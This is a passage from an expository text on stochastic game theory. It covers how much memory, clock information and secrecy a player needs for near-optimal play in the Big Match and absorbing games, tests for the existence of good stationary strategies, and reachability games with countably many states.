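Player 1 can come close to the value with far fewer memory states than one per stage. The number he needs depends on whether he has a clock, whether player 2 can see the memory state, and whether player 1 may update it at random. If the updates are deterministic, the memory is always public.

The table shows what a player can achieve with a given number of memory states. Keeping track of K states takes log₂K bits, so if the number of states is a power of log n, the player needs only on the order of log log n bits.

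| Games | Clock | Memory | Memory states by stage n | Guarantee for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Match | no | public or private | any fixed number | nothing |
| Big Match | yes | public | any fixed number | nothing |
| Big Match | yes | private | 2 | ε-optimal |
| Absorbing games | yes | private | 3 | ε-optimal |
| Absorbing games | no | private | a power of log n | ε-optimal |
| All finite games | no | public | order of log n | uniformly ε-optimal |

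In the last two rows, player 1 stays within the stated number with high probability but not with certainty.

### Finite memory without a clock

If player 1 plays the Big Match with K memory states and no clock, his strategy consists of finitely many probabilities. Let ρ be the smallest positive one. Player 2 can reply by picking 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise for the first N stages, then always picking 1.

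From any memory state where player 1 might still stop, the shortest route to a stop takes at most K stages. At each stage of that route, player 2 makes the necessary pick with probability at least ε, and player 1 makes the necessary random move with probability at least ρ. Player 1 therefore stops within the next K stages with probability at least (ερ)^K. If N is large enough, then by stage N he has almost certainly either stopped or reached a memory state from which he can never stop. If he has stopped, then with probability 1−ε player 2 had picked 0, in which case player 1 gets 0 for ever. If he can never stop, he earns 0 at every stage after N. His long-run average is therefore at most about 2ε.

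With two memory states and ρ = ε = 0.01, the probability of stopping is at least 10⁻⁸ in every two stages, so a billion stages are enough for player 2. Player 2 never looks at the memory, so hiding it doesn't help player 1. Choosing at random between several such strategies before play starts doesn't help either, because player 2 can wait longer.

This reply works because ρ stays the same throughout the game. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) extends the argument to memory that grows slowly. If player 1 uses only f(n) memory states by stage n, some of his probabilities have to fall below about n^(−1/(2f(n))). With five memory states by stage 10²⁰, for example, this bound is 1/100, and with fewer states it is smaller.

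Without a clock, the number of memory states therefore has to grow without limit. Player 1 updates his memory by the same rule at every stage, so if one stage adds no new state to those he could have reached, no later stage will either. So the number of states he could have reached must grow by at least one per stage, to at least n by stage n. With deterministic updating, the Blackwell–Ferguson tally uses as few states as possible, up to a constant factor. With random updating, there are still at least n possible states by stage n, but player 1 may be very unlikely to reach most of them.

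### Counting only a sample

Hansen and colleagues mention two ways to use randomness to reduce the memory a tally needs. Player 1 can keep an approximate count, or he can count exactly but only at a random sample of stages, which is the method they choose.

They divide the game into epochs, with epoch i lasting 2ⁱ stages on average, and divide epoch i into i sub-epochs. In each sub-epoch player 1 samples i² stages, deciding at random before each stage whether to sample it. He always continues at the stages he doesn't sample. At the sampled stages he plays a variant of the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy. If k is the number of 0s minus the number of 1s among the samples of this sub-epoch, he stops with probability

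ξ⁴(1−ξ)^(i+k),

or with probability ξ⁴ if i+k is negative, where ξ = ε².

Player 1 resets k at the start of each sub-epoch, so k stays between −i² and i² in epoch i. He also remembers the epoch, the sub-epoch, the number of samples taken and whether to sample the next stage. This takes at most 4i⁶ memory states in total by the end of epoch i, or roughly 4(log₂n)⁶ by stage n. This bound falls below one state per stage only after about four billion stages.

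The strategy must not stop too often against a 0. In a sub-epoch of epoch i, player 1's chance of stopping and losing exceeds his chance of stopping and winning by at most ξ³(1−ξ)ⁱ, up to a factor close to 1. These excesses add up to at most ξ over all sub-epochs.

The strategy also has to punish player 2 for picking 1 too often. If player 1's average keeps falling clearly below 1/2, then in infinitely many epochs some sub-epoch contains too many 1s. This almost always shows up in the samples, since the probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially in i². By the end of such a sub-epoch, i+k is below 0 and player 1 stops with probability at least ξ⁴. This happens infinitely often, so he eventually stops with probability 1.

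With longer epochs, the memory can grow as slowly as player 1 likes. But player 2 can then put a long run of 1s and a long run of 0s in the same sub-epoch, and the samples show only the overall mix. Hansen and colleagues prove that player 1's strategy is still ε-optimal if he receives the limit superior of his average payoff. They don't know whether so little memory is enough for the limit inferior.

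The memory has to be private. If player 2 knew which stages player 1 samples, he would pick 0 at those stages and 1 at all the others, which are almost all of the stages.

A player can produce a probability of 2⁻ˣ using only about log₂x bits of memory, by tossing a fair coin x times and counting the tosses. Hansen and colleagues use this to build a version of the strategy that tosses at most one coin per stage and still needs only on the order of log log n bits.

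### A clock and one secret bit

The 2016 paper also proves that finite memory with deterministic updating is worthless in the Big Match, even with a clock. Its abstract seems to claim this for all finite memory, but the proof doesn't cover random updating. In 2018, Hansen and colleagues showed that with random updating, player 1 can guarantee 1/2−ε using a clock and one bit of private memory.

Play again consists of epochs, and player 1 uses the clock to know when each one begins. He starts each epoch armed and may disarm himself during it. Let s be the length of the epoch and p = 1−ε.

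1. At the start of the epoch he secretly draws a stopping stage. He draws stage j of the epoch with probability εp^(s−j), and with the remaining probability, pˢ, he draws none.
2. Each time player 2 picks 0, player 1 disarms himself with probability 1−p².
3. At the stage he has drawn, he stops if he is still armed. If he is disarmed, he continues until the epoch ends.

He doesn't have to store the stage he drew, because he can make the draw one stage at a time. At stage j, if he is armed, he stops with probability

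εp^(s−j) / (1 − εp^(s−1) − εp^(s−2) − … − εp^(s−j+1)),

which is the chance that the draw is j given that it is no earlier stage. The clock supplies j, so he has to remember only whether he is armed.

To stop at stage j, player 1 must draw j and must have remained armed after every earlier 0. Let k be the number of 0s minus the number of 1s that player 2 has picked so far in the epoch. Counting the factors of p gives

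probability of stopping at stage j = εp^(s−1+k).

Each 0 multiplies this probability by p and each 1 divides it by p. This is because the passing of time multiplies it by 1/p at every stage, and the chance of disarming after a 0 also multiplies it by p². Player 1 thus responds to the same tally as in the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy without knowing its value.

For example, let p = 1/2 and s = 3, and suppose player 2 picks 0, 1 and 1. Player 1 stops at the first stage with probability 1/8, and loses if he does. He stops at the second with probability 1/16 and at the third with probability 1/8, and wins if he stops at either. If player 2 instead picks 0 three times, the probabilities are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and player 1 loses if he stops at any of the three stages.

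Player 1's risk in each epoch is small because most of his gains and losses balance. Suppose a 0 raises the tally from k to k+1, and a later 1 lowers it back to k. His probability of stopping at the 1 and winning is p times his probability of stopping at the 0 and losing. Since p is close to 1, these almost cancel, and only picks without a partner matter:

- If the epoch has more 0s than 1s, the unpaired picks are 0s, and the probabilities of stopping at them add up to less than p^(s−1).
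- If the 1s outnumber the 0s by αs, the unpaired picks are 1s, and player 1 gains a probability of p^((1−α)s) − pˢ of stopping and winning.

Hansen and colleagues choose the length of epoch i so that pˢ is about 1/i^(1+ε). The risks of all epochs then have a finite sum, which player 1 makes small by always continuing in the early epochs. In an epoch where the 1s outnumber the 0s by at least εs, he gains a probability of about 1/i^(1−ε²), and these gains have an infinite sum. Player 2 can therefore make only a vanishing share of the epochs bad for player 1 before player 1 stops and wins. The Markov strategy for the shuttle game also combines an infinite sum of threats with a finite sum of risks.

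The strategy saves memory but takes a very long time to work. In the proof, with ε = 0.1, player 1 continues for about 10²³ stages before he first considers stopping, and the strategy then guarantees him an average of only 0.25 in long games. The epochs are short; epoch 10²⁴, for example, lasts 576 stages.

Since player 1 starts afresh in each epoch, he could also follow this strategy with a clock and a memory of roughly the last K·log n/ε stages at stage n, for some constant K. Remembering any fixed number of recent stages would not help him. Hansen and colleagues also cite a theorem of Levy that player 1 has ε-optimal strategies in every finite game even if he learns about each action after a delay. At stage n, this delay may be of the order of n/(log n)^β for any β above 1.

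Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2021) prove in *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* that a clock and three memory states, which take two bits to store, are enough to play absorbing games in general near-optimally. The theorem also covers games with infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact, as closed intervals are.

### Why the bit has to stay secret

If player 2 could see the bit, he would pick 0 whenever player 1 is armed and 1 otherwise, so player 1 would stop only against a 0. With ε = 0.1, player 1 stays armed for about five stages per epoch on average, so in epoch 10²⁴ he would earn 1 at about five of the 576 stages and 0 at the others. As the epochs get longer, his average payoff would tend to 0.

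No other strategy with a fixed number of public memory states does better in the Big Match, even with a clock and random updating. Let K be the number of memory states, and let a rule for player 2 specify a pick for every stage and every memory state of player 1. For any small δ, player 2 constructs a sequence of rules:

1. He starts with the rule of always picking 0.
2. He finds all the stages at which player 1 still expects δ or more under the current rule. Most of this comes from continuing against a 0, so at each of these stages player 1 must be in some memory state where player 2 picks 0 with probability at least δ/(3K).
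3. Player 1 can stop only once, so the chances that he stops in these memory states must add up to a finite number. From some late stage on, their remaining sum is tiny, and player 2 can safely switch to 1 in them. He starts late enough to keep the total probability that player 1 ever stops against a 1 below δ/3.
4. The new picks may lead player 1's memory into other states, where player 2 still picks 0. Player 2 then repeats the procedure with the new rule.

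At any late stage, each rule that leaves player 1 with δ or more causes player 2 to switch to 1 in one more memory state. There are only K memory states, so at most K+1 rules in the sequence can leave player 1 with that much at that stage. If player 2 chooses one of more than (K+1)/δ rules at random before play starts, player 1 expects less than 2δ at every late stage. With two memory states and δ = 0.01, 301 rules are enough. The argument relies on player 2 seeing the memory state, since his action depends on it.

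Player 1 can also create the secrecy before the game by tossing a coin for every future stage to decide whether 0 or 1 will stand for "armed" at that stage. Player 2 can then see the coded bit but learns nothing from it without the code. Any particular code gives a strategy with two public memory states, which is therefore worthless. But Hansen and colleagues point out that choosing the code at random gives a mixture exactly as good as the strategy with a secret bit. Although the code is infinitely long, it doesn't count as memory because player 1 never updates it.

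### A logarithmic score for every finite game

The Mertens–Neyman strategy works in every finite game, but storing its score takes a number of memory states proportional to n. Player 1 can reduce this to the order of log n, with public memory and no clock, by using approximate counting, which Morris introduced in 1978 for counting large numbers in small registers. An approximate counter stores only the rough size of a number and changes less often as the number grows.

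Player 1 allows his score s only the values M, γM, γ²M, γ³M and so on, with γ = 1+ε/9. His memory state is the exponent of γ. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and after each stage he works out the change

d = rₜ − v(zₜ₊₁) + ε/2,

where v is the discounted value at his current discount rate. This is the Mertens–Neyman update with a different bonus. He then moves the score at random:

- If d is positive, he raises the score from s to γs with probability d/(s(γ−1)).
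- If d is negative, he lowers it from s to s/γ with probability |d|/(s(1−1/γ)), unless it is already at M.
- Otherwise he leaves it unchanged.

An upward move adds s(γ−1) to the score s, so the expected change is exactly d. The same is true for downward moves above the floor. With ε = 0.1 and a score of 10,000, for example, the next value up is about 10,111, so if d is 0.5, the player moves up with probability 0.0045. As in the original strategy, he plays optimally for the discount rate 1/(s·(ln s)²).

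The earlier proof relies mostly on the expected change in the score, so it still works with small adjustments. The score now moves by 111 points at a time instead of about one, so each move changes the discount rate and the discounted values more. But the moves are correspondingly rarer, and the average error per stage is still a small fraction of ε times the discount rate, so the bonus still covers it. This requires neighbouring values of the score to be close together. If γ were 2, the discount rate would more than halve at every upward move, and the bonus would be too small to cover the error.

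The score rises by at most 2 per stage on average, so its expected value after n stages is at most M+2n. Its logarithm, and with it the memory state, therefore grows only in proportion to log n. For n of at least M, the probability that player 1 has gone beyond memory state C·ln n by stage n is at most 1/n², where

C = 4/ln γ, or about 36/ε.

Halving ε roughly doubles the number of memory states. If player 1 has a clock and may use it to update his memory, he can stay within a similar limit with certainty.

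As in the original strategy, M is enormous. For ε = 0.1 it has to be at least e⁸⁰, or about 5·10³⁴, and the payoff guarantee starts only after more than 10⁴² stages. If the game needs no larger M than this, player 1 will almost certainly use at most about 36,000 memory states by stage 10⁴³, so 16 bits are enough to store the current state. Counting the stages exactly would take 143 bits.

### Open problems

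The main open problem, according to Hansen and colleagues, is whether each player has an ε-optimal strategy with finite memory in every stochastic game. The Big Match shows that such a strategy would need both a clock and private memory. Each player has one in every absorbing game, but as of 2025 it was unknown whether they always exist in finite games with several non-absorbing states.

It was also unknown whether public memory has to grow as fast as log n. The impossibility proof for the Big Match shows only that no fixed number of public memory states is enough, so much slower growth, such as log log n, could suffice. The logarithmic strategy is uniformly ε-optimal, but it was not known whether some strategy with as little public memory is also ε-optimal for the limit inferior of the average payoff. For the limit superior, private memory can grow as slowly as the player likes in absorbing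 games, but nobody had determined how slowly public memory can grow.

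## How can one tell whether a given game has good stationary strategies?

The simplest check is whether the game belongs to a class in which both players always have good stationary strategies, such as the unichain or single-controller games. Games outside these classes may have them too. The finite check from the first section tests one stationary strategy at a time, but there are infinitely many, so we need a way to judge them all at once.

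### The discounted value in powers of λ

In 1976 Bewley and Kohlberg showed that every finite game has a whole number M such that, for all λ close enough to 0,

v_λ(z) = c₀(z) + c₁(z)·λ^(1/M) + c₂(z)·λ^(2/M) + …

The number c₀(z) is the long-run average value from state z. In the two-state game of the first section, the value from state 1 is 1/(1+√λ) = 1 − √λ + λ − …, so M = 2. In the three-state game of perfect information, the value from state 1 is 2 − λ − λ²/2 − …, and M = 1. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, notes that some optimal mixed actions have expansions of the same kind.

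Federgruen (1977) outlines the proof in *On the functional equations in undiscounted and sensitive discounted stochastic games*. It uses a principle of Tarski's about statements built from addition, multiplication, comparisons of size, logical connectives and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". If such a statement is true of the real numbers, it is true in every real closed field, a number system with the same algebraic rules. One such statement is that the Shapley equation has a solution for every λ between 0 and 1. Series in fractional powers of λ form a real closed field if we treat λ as a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. The Shapley equation therefore has a solution made of such series, and for small λ their sums are the discounted values.

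### What a fractional power rules out

If both players have optimal stationary strategies for the long-run average, the expansion contains no power of λ between 0 and 1. Vrieze derives this by fixing one player's optimal stationary strategy.

Suppose player 1 commits to an optimal stationary strategy α. Against each pure stationary reply, his discounted payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. It converges to the long-run average payoff as λ goes to 0, and for small λ it differs from this limit by at most a constant times λ. Each of the limits is at least v(z), because α is optimal. Since player 2 has only finitely many pure stationary replies, and one of them is a best reply, there is a constant C such that

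v_λ(z) ≥ v(z) − Cλ.

If player 2 has an optimal stationary strategy, v_λ(z) is likewise at most v(z) + Cλ. Together, the two bounds rule out a term such as √λ, which is much larger than Cλ when λ is small.

If the first fractional term is negative, it violates player 1's bound, so player 1 has no optimal stationary strategy. If it is positive, the same is true of player 2. In the two-state game the term is −√λ, so player 1 has no optimal stationary strategy, as we found directly in the first section.

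### A worked example

The following game has one state that is not absorbing:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Bottom | 0 for ever | 1, play goes on |

This is the hide-or-run game with the players' roles reversed. Player 2 now hides (Right) or runs (Left), and he pays 1 at every stage when he is not yet home.

The Shapley equation requires the discounted value v to be the value of the matrix with 1 and b on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, where b = λ + (1−λ)v. That value is b/(1+b). To check that v = √λ/(1+√λ) is the solution, write 1−λ as (1−√λ)(1+√λ). Then

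b = λ + (1−√λ)·√λ = √λ,

and b/(1+b) is √λ/(1+√λ), as required. With λ = 0.01 the value is 1/11.

The expansion is √λ − λ + …, so the long-run value is its limit, 0. By the test, the players cannot both have optimal stationary strategies, and the positive sign of √λ shows that player 2 lacks one. Every strategy is optimal for player 1, because no payoff is negative and so he gets at least 0 whatever he plays.

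We can check the result for player 2 directly. Suppose he plays Left with probability y at every stage. If y = 0, player 1 plays Bottom forever and earns 1 per stage. If y > 0, player 1's best reply is Top, which ends the game immediately and gives him an expected payoff of y. Player 2 can therefore keep player 1's payoff down to any ε > 0 by playing Left with probability ε, but no stationary strategy keeps it down to 0.

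The test thus says nothing about ε-optimal strategies. Here a fractional power appears although both players have ε-optimal stationary strategies.

### Where the test falls short

A game can also pass the test and still lack good stationary strategies. The discounted value of the Big Match is 1/2 for every λ, so its expansion contains no powers of λ, yet no stationary strategy of player 1 guarantees more than 0. The expansion describes only the payoffs players can get when they may choose a different strategy for each λ, as player 1 must in the Big Match.

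*On Stochastic Games with Stationary Optimal Strategies* (Bewley and Kohlberg, 1978) gives separate necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is that the expansion of the discounted value has no fractional powers below λ. A sufficient condition, which Thuijsman also credits to Bewley and Kohlberg, is that each player has a single stationary strategy that is optimal in the discounted game for all small λ. One can check this by substituting the expansion into the matrices of the Shapley equation and seeing whether one mixed action stays optimal in each state as λ goes to 0.

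The two conditions are not equivalent. The smuggler in the inspection game does not meet the sufficient condition, because his best probability of choosing site A changes with λ, but his limit strategy is still optimal.

The gap closes if the long-run value is the same number g from every state. In that case the absence of fractional powers is sufficient as well as necessary, as Vrieze (1979), in *Characterization of optimal stationary strategies in undiscounted stochastic games*, explains. Write v_λ(z) as g + λ·w_λ(z), put this into the Shapley equation and divide by λ. The result is

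g + w_λ(z) = val[ r(z, i, j) + (1−λ)·Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·w_λ(z′) ].

If there are no fractional powers, w_λ converges as λ goes to 0. The limit solves the λ-free equation from the section on discounting, which gives optimal stationary strategies. If there is a fractional power, w_λ is unbounded as λ goes to 0. In the two-state game, for example, w_λ(1) is about −1/√λ.

### Three linked equations

When the value differs between states, one equation is not enough, because a player also has to avoid drifting into worse states. Vrieze found a system of three equations that has a solution exactly when both players have optimal stationary strategies. The unknowns are the numbers v(z), w₁(z) and w₂(z) for every state z:

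- Value equation: v(z) = val[ Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·v(z′) ].
- Player 1's equation: v(z) + w₁(z) = val₁[ r(z, i, j) + Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·w₁(z′) ].
- Player 2's equation: v(z) + w₂(z) = val₂[ r(z, i, j) + Σ p(z′ | z, i, j)·w₂(z′) ].

In val₁, player 1 may use only mixed actions that are optimal in the matrix game of the value equation, while player 2 may use any action. In val₂, the restriction applies to player 2 instead. The optimal mixed actions of a matrix game are all mixtures of finitely many of them, so each restricted game is again a matrix game, with these as the restricted player's rows or columns.

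In any solution, v(z) is the long-run value, and optimal play in the game of player 1's equation gives him an optimal stationary strategy. To see why, suppose he plays this way against some stationary strategy of player 2. Since he uses only actions that are optimal in the value equation, v of the current state never falls on average. His own equation ensures that in every state

v(z) + w₁(z) ≤ (expected payoff in z) + (expected w₁ of the next state).

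If we average this over an endless play, the w₁ terms cancel, so player 1's long-run average payoff is at least the average of v over the states visited, which is at least v of the starting state. The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed applies to player 2.

In the Big Match, v is 1/2 in the main state and 0 and 1 in the absorbing states. The matrix of the value equation in the main state is

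| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 |

Player 1's only optimal action here is to continue with certainty. His equation then has the smaller of 1 + w₁ and 0 + w₁ on the right-hand side, so it becomes 1/2 + w₁ = w₁, which is impossible. Player 2's equation has a solution, with w₂ = 0 everywhere, which gives his coin toss.

Federgruen earlier studied a system of two equations in which both players are restricted at the same time. It has a solution whenever both players have optimal stationary strategies, but the converse holds only if the value is the same from every state. In the Big Match, player 2's optimal actions in the matrix above are those that pick 1 with probability at most 1/2. If he can use only these, continuing earns player 1 at least 1/2 and the equation has a solution. But in the real game, player 2 can safely pick 1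 every time against a player who always continues.

The three equations determine whether optimal stationary strategies exist, but solving them may not give all such strategies. Thuijsman mentions an example by Vrieze with an optimal stationary strategy that no solution gives.

### Minimising the gap

Neither the expansion nor the equations detects strategies that are only ε-optimal. *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (Filar, Schultz and colleagues, 1991) gives a test that does. It searches for stationary strategies α for player 1 and β for player 2 that minimize the gap between the most player 1 can get against β and the least player 1 can get by playing α.

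For each state, the search also chooses an upper bound u(z), a lower bound l(z) and two auxiliary numbers d(z) and e(z). Write r(z, i, β) for the expected payoff when player 1 plays i and player 2 follows β, and similarly for transitions. For every action i of player 1, the numbers must satisfy

u(z) ≥ Σ p(z′ | z, i, β)·u(z′) and u(z) + d(z) ≥ r(z, i, β) + Σ p(z′ | z, i, β)·d(z′).

For every action j of player 2, they must satisfy

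l(z) ≤ Σ p(z′ | z, α, j)·l(z′) and l(z) + e(z) ≤ r(z, α, j) + Σ p(z′ | z, α, j)·e(z′).

By the averaging argument above, player 1 can get at most u(z) against β and can guarantee at least l(z) by playing α. The aim is to minimize the sum of u(z) − l(z) over all states. With suitable auxiliary numbers both bounds are exact, so this sum measures how far the pair is from optimal.

If the sum is ε, both strategies are ε-optimal. Both players have ε-optimal stationary strategies for every ε > 0 exactly when the sum can be made arbitrarily close to 0, and they have optimal ones exactly when it can equal 0. Flesch and colleagues showed that a player who has an optimal strategy of any kind also has ε-optimal stationary strategies for every ε > 0, so if the sum cannot be made arbitrarily close to 0, at least one player has no optimal strategy.

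In the Big Match, α secures at most 0 and β concedes at least 1/2, so the smallest possible sum is 1/2. In the worked example, player 2 reduces the sum to ε by playing Left with probability ε. In the main state, d must then be at least 1/ε − 2, which is 98 for ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks, d grows without limit, and the sum never reaches 0.

The constraints multiply unknown probabilities by unknown bounds, so the programme is nonlinear and a numerical search may stop at a local optimum. A small sum proves that the strategies found are good, but good stationary strategies may still exist when the search ends with a large sum.

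Filar and colleagues also give a programme for games in which the players' interests need not be opposed, but there a result near 0 proves much less. In Thuijsman's example, a single player can stay in a state where he gets 1 or move to a state where he gets 0 for ever. If he moves with probability ε at each stage, the programme can return ε, although he ends up with 0 and would have got 1 by staying.

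### Why a computer can decide the question

In principle, we can answer this question with certainty for every game with rational payoffs and probabilities, because we can write it as a first-order statement about the real numbers. In 1951 Tarski published a procedure that decides whether any such statement is true.

The best guarantee from stationary play is a maximum over α of a minimum over finitely many pure stationary replies. For each reply, the long-run average payoffs g(z) are the solution of

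g(z) = Σ P(z, z′)·g(z′) and g(z) + h(z) = r(z) + Σ P(z, z′)·h(z′),

where P and r are the transition probabilities and expected payoffs under α and that reply. The numbers h(z) are not unique, but every solution has the same g(z). These are polynomial equations in g, h and the probabilities in α. The sudden jumps of the long-run average do no harm, because the equations hold on both sides of a jump.

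We can also describe the long-run value v(z) in this language, as the limit of the solutions of the Shapley equation as λ goes to 0. We can express the value of a matrix game because a number is the value exactly when each player has a mixed action that guarantees it. The full statement for player 1 is that for every ε > 0 there is a stationary strategy α such that g(z) ≥ v(z) − ε for every pure stationary reply and every state z. Removing ε gives the corresponding statement about optimal strategies.

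In the two-state game, for example, the statement with ε is true and the one without it is false. The procedure is rarely practical for larger games, because the computing time grows extremely fast with the number of unknowns.

### Easy starting states

If a game as a whole fails these tests, a player may still have a good stationary strategy from some starting states. Vrieze calls a state easy for a player who can secure the value from it with a stationary strategy, and ε-easy if he can do so up to any ε above 0. Tijs and Vrieze proved in 1986 that every finite game has at least one easy state for each player. Thuijsman gives a simpler proof and locates these states:

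- The states with the highest value are all ε-easy for player 2, and at least one of them is easy for player 1.
- The states with the lowest value are all ε-easy for player 1, and at least one of them is easy for player 2.

The ε-easy states come from the averaging argument in the section on discounting. By that argument, player 2 can keep the long-run average close to the largest value or below it, which is all he needs when play starts in a state with that value.

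To find an easy state for player 1, let α be the limit of his discounted-optimal strategies and β a stationary best reply to α. By the limit theorem, the discounted payoffs of these strategies against β, starting from a highest-valued state, converge to a mixture of the averages in the ergodic classes of α and β. This limit is at least the highest value, so some class has an average at least that high. Since β is a best reply to α, player 1 secures the highest value by playing α from any state in that class.

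Only some of the highest-valued states need be easy for player 1, as Thuijsman shows with a game of four states. State 3 pays 1 for ever and state 4 pays 0 for ever. In the other two states both players choose:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 0, stay in state 1 | 0, move to state 2 |
| State 1, Bottom | 1, move to state 3 | 0, move to state 4 |
| State 2, Top | 0, stay in state 2 | 2, stay in state 2 |
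| State 2, Bottom | 1, move to state 3 | 0, move to state 1 |

The value is 1 from states 1, 2 and 3, and 0 from state 4. Player 2 can keep player 1's payoff to at most 1 by always playing Left. Player 1 can play Bottom with probability √λ/(1+√λ) in states 1 and 2. In the discounted game, this guarantees player 1 at least (1−√λ)/(1+√λ) from state 1 and 1/(1+√λ) from state 2, and both amounts tend to 1 as λ goes to 0.

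But from states 1 and 2, every stationary strategy of player 1 secures only 0 in the long run. In each of these states, player 2 plays Left if player 1 never plays Bottom there, and Right otherwise. If player 1 never plays Bottom in state 1, play then settles in a state that pays 0 at every stage. If he sometimes does, play either stays in state 2 at a payoff of 0 or keeps returning to state 1 until it reaches state 4.

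Under discounting, player 1 collects enough before the ruin to make up for it. With λ = 0.0001, player 1 plays Bottom with probability 1/101. If player 2 always plays Right, play reaches state 4 after about 10,000 stages on average, most of them spent in state 2 at a payoff of 2. These stages carry about half of the discounted weight, so player 1 still gets about 1. The long-run average, however, depends only on the payoffs after the ruin.

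State 3 is therefore the only highest-valued state that is easy, or even ε-easy, for player 1. With a clock, he can also do well from the other two by using the probabilities of about 1/(Kn) from the shuttle game. Apart from one chance at the beginning, he reaches state 4 only if he plays Bottom in state 2 and later plays it again in state 1, which is unlikely for large K.

Some states are ε-easy for neither player. In another of Thuijsman's examples, each player faces a kind of Big Match in the same state, whose value lies strictly between the highest and lowest state values. In 2003, Vrieze knew of no algorithm for finding easy states. Tarski's procedure can find them in principle, because the statement in the last section can be restricted to a single starting state.

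## Do the answers hold with infinitely many states or actions, or with more than two players?

Tarski's procedure and the other tests in the last section work only with finitely many states and actions and two players with opposed interests. Without these limits, stationary strategies fail even in some types of games where they are always good enough under the limits. The clearest example is reachability games, where player 1 tries to reach a target.

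### The Big Match on the numbers

In a finite reachability game, player 1 has for every ε > 0 a single stationary strategy that is ε-optimal from every state. With countably many states and finitely many actions, he still has an ε-optimal stationary strategy from each starting state, by a theorem of Secchi, but the strategy may depend on the starting state (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022, *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*).

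In a game with n states, this distinction doesn't matter. We can add a new state from which play moves to each original state with probability 1/n, and a strategy that is ε/n-optimal from the new state is ε-optimal from every original state. This argument fails with infinitely many states, because no probability distribution gives them all the same positive probability.

Nowak and Raghavan showed in 1991 that the distinction then does matter. Their game has the states 0, 1, 2, … and player 1 wins if play reaches 0. In every state x above 0 the players choose as in the Big Match:

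| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | move to x−1 | move to x+1 |
| Stop | player 1 loses | player 1 wins |

The value from state x is (x+2)/(2x+2), which is 3/4 from state 1 and always more than 1/2. The state now does the work of the tally in the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy. If play starts in state x, player 1 can stop in state i with probability

1/(x+N−i+1)²,

and he then wins with probability at least N/(2N+2). This strategy looks only at the current state i, but it is designed for one starting state x. With x = 1,000 and N = 49, it wins with probability at least 0.49 from state 1,000. From state 1,049 it stops immediately with certainty, and player 2 beats it by picking 0.

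Every stationary strategy has a weakness of this kind. Let f(x) be the probability that player 1 stops in state x.

- If the sum of all f(x) is finite, player 2 always picks 1. The state then only rises, so player 1 can win only by stopping. From state x the probability of this is at most f(x) + f(x+1) + …, which goes to 0 as x grows.
- If the sum is infinite, player 2 always picks 0. Player 1 then wins only if he gets all the way down to 0 without stopping, which has probability (1−f(x))(1−f(x−1))…(1−f(1)). This also goes to 0 as x grows.

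So from states far enough out, player 1 wins with probability close to 0, although the value is above 1/2. Markov strategies fail in the ordinary Big Match for the same reason, with the stage number in place of the state.

Fristedt and colleagues studied a version on all the integers, in which player 1 also wins if the state takes arbitrarily low values. The value is 1/2 from every state. Player 2 can guarantee it by tossing a fair coin at every stage, but player 1 has no optimal strategy.

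### One public bit is enough

Kiefer and colleagues prove that player 1 can avoid this failure with one bit of public memory and no clock. In every reachability game with countably many states and finitely many actions, he has a strategy of this kind that is ε-optimal from every starting state. In the ordinary Big Match, by contrast, no fixed number of public memory states is enough, even with a clock.

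The bit gives each state two copies, 0 and 1, and player 1 always starts in copy 0. He lists the states as s₁, s₂, s₃, … and fixes his mixed actions in rounds:

1. He takes a stationary strategy that is nearly optimal from s₁ even if he counts only the wins in which play stays within some finite set R of states. He fixes its mixed actions for s₁ in copy 0, and for the other states of R only in copy 1.
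2. Copy 0 of those other states is still free, so a player who starts there isn't bound by a plan made for s₁. In the next round, player 1 fixes copy 0 of these states and of s₂, using a strategy that is nearly optimal from all of them. Any new states that this strategy needs again go into copy 1.
3. He continues in this way until he has fixed every state.

Round k lowers what player 1 can achieve from any state in copy 0 by at most ε/2ᵏ, so all rounds together lower it by at most ε.

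### Games in which only one player chooses at a time

In a finite game of perfect information, both players have optimal strategies that are pure and stationary. In a reachability game with countably many states and finitely many choices in each state, player 1 still has an ε-optimal pure stationary strategy from any given starting state, but he may have no optimal strategy, even if he plays alone.

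Ornstein proved in 1969 that a single player always has one pure stationary strategy that is ε-optimal from every state, but this fails with two players. Kiefer and colleagues change the game on the numbers so that player 1 first announces a probability of stopping, 1/j for some whole number j, and player 2 then picks 0 or 1. Player 1 counts up to j one step at a time, so each state offers only two choices. The announcement does not hurt player 1, because a good strategy has to work even against an opponent who knows it. The argument with f(x) therefore applies again, and no stationary strategy is ε-optimal from every state when ε is below 1/2. One public bit is again enough, and player 1 needs no randomness to update it or to choose his moves.

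Securing the value exactly can take more memory. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) describes a countable game of perfect information in which player 1 has an optimal strategy but no optimal Markov strategy. Player 2 can make a mistake that slightly raises the value of the current state. Player 1 can then make a slightly inferior move towards the target and still secure the original value. He gets less than the value if he makes this move when player 2 has made no mistake, but if he never makes it, player 2 can keep him from the target by making smaller and smaller mistakes forever. Player 1 cannot tell from the state and the stage number whether player 2 has made a mistake, but one extra bit of memory can record it. A clock and one public bit are enough for optimal play in all such games whenever an optimal strategy exists.

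If a game has finitely many states and player 2 has finitely many actions, player 2's mistakes cannot become arbitrarily small. The 2024 paper proves that player 1 then has a single stationary strategy that is ε-optimal from every state and exactly optimal from each state where an optimal strategy exists. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux had proved this for finite action sets, and the new proof also allows player 1 infinitely many actions. The result fails for the long-run average payoff, as the two-state game in the first section shows.

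### Average payoffs with infinitely many states

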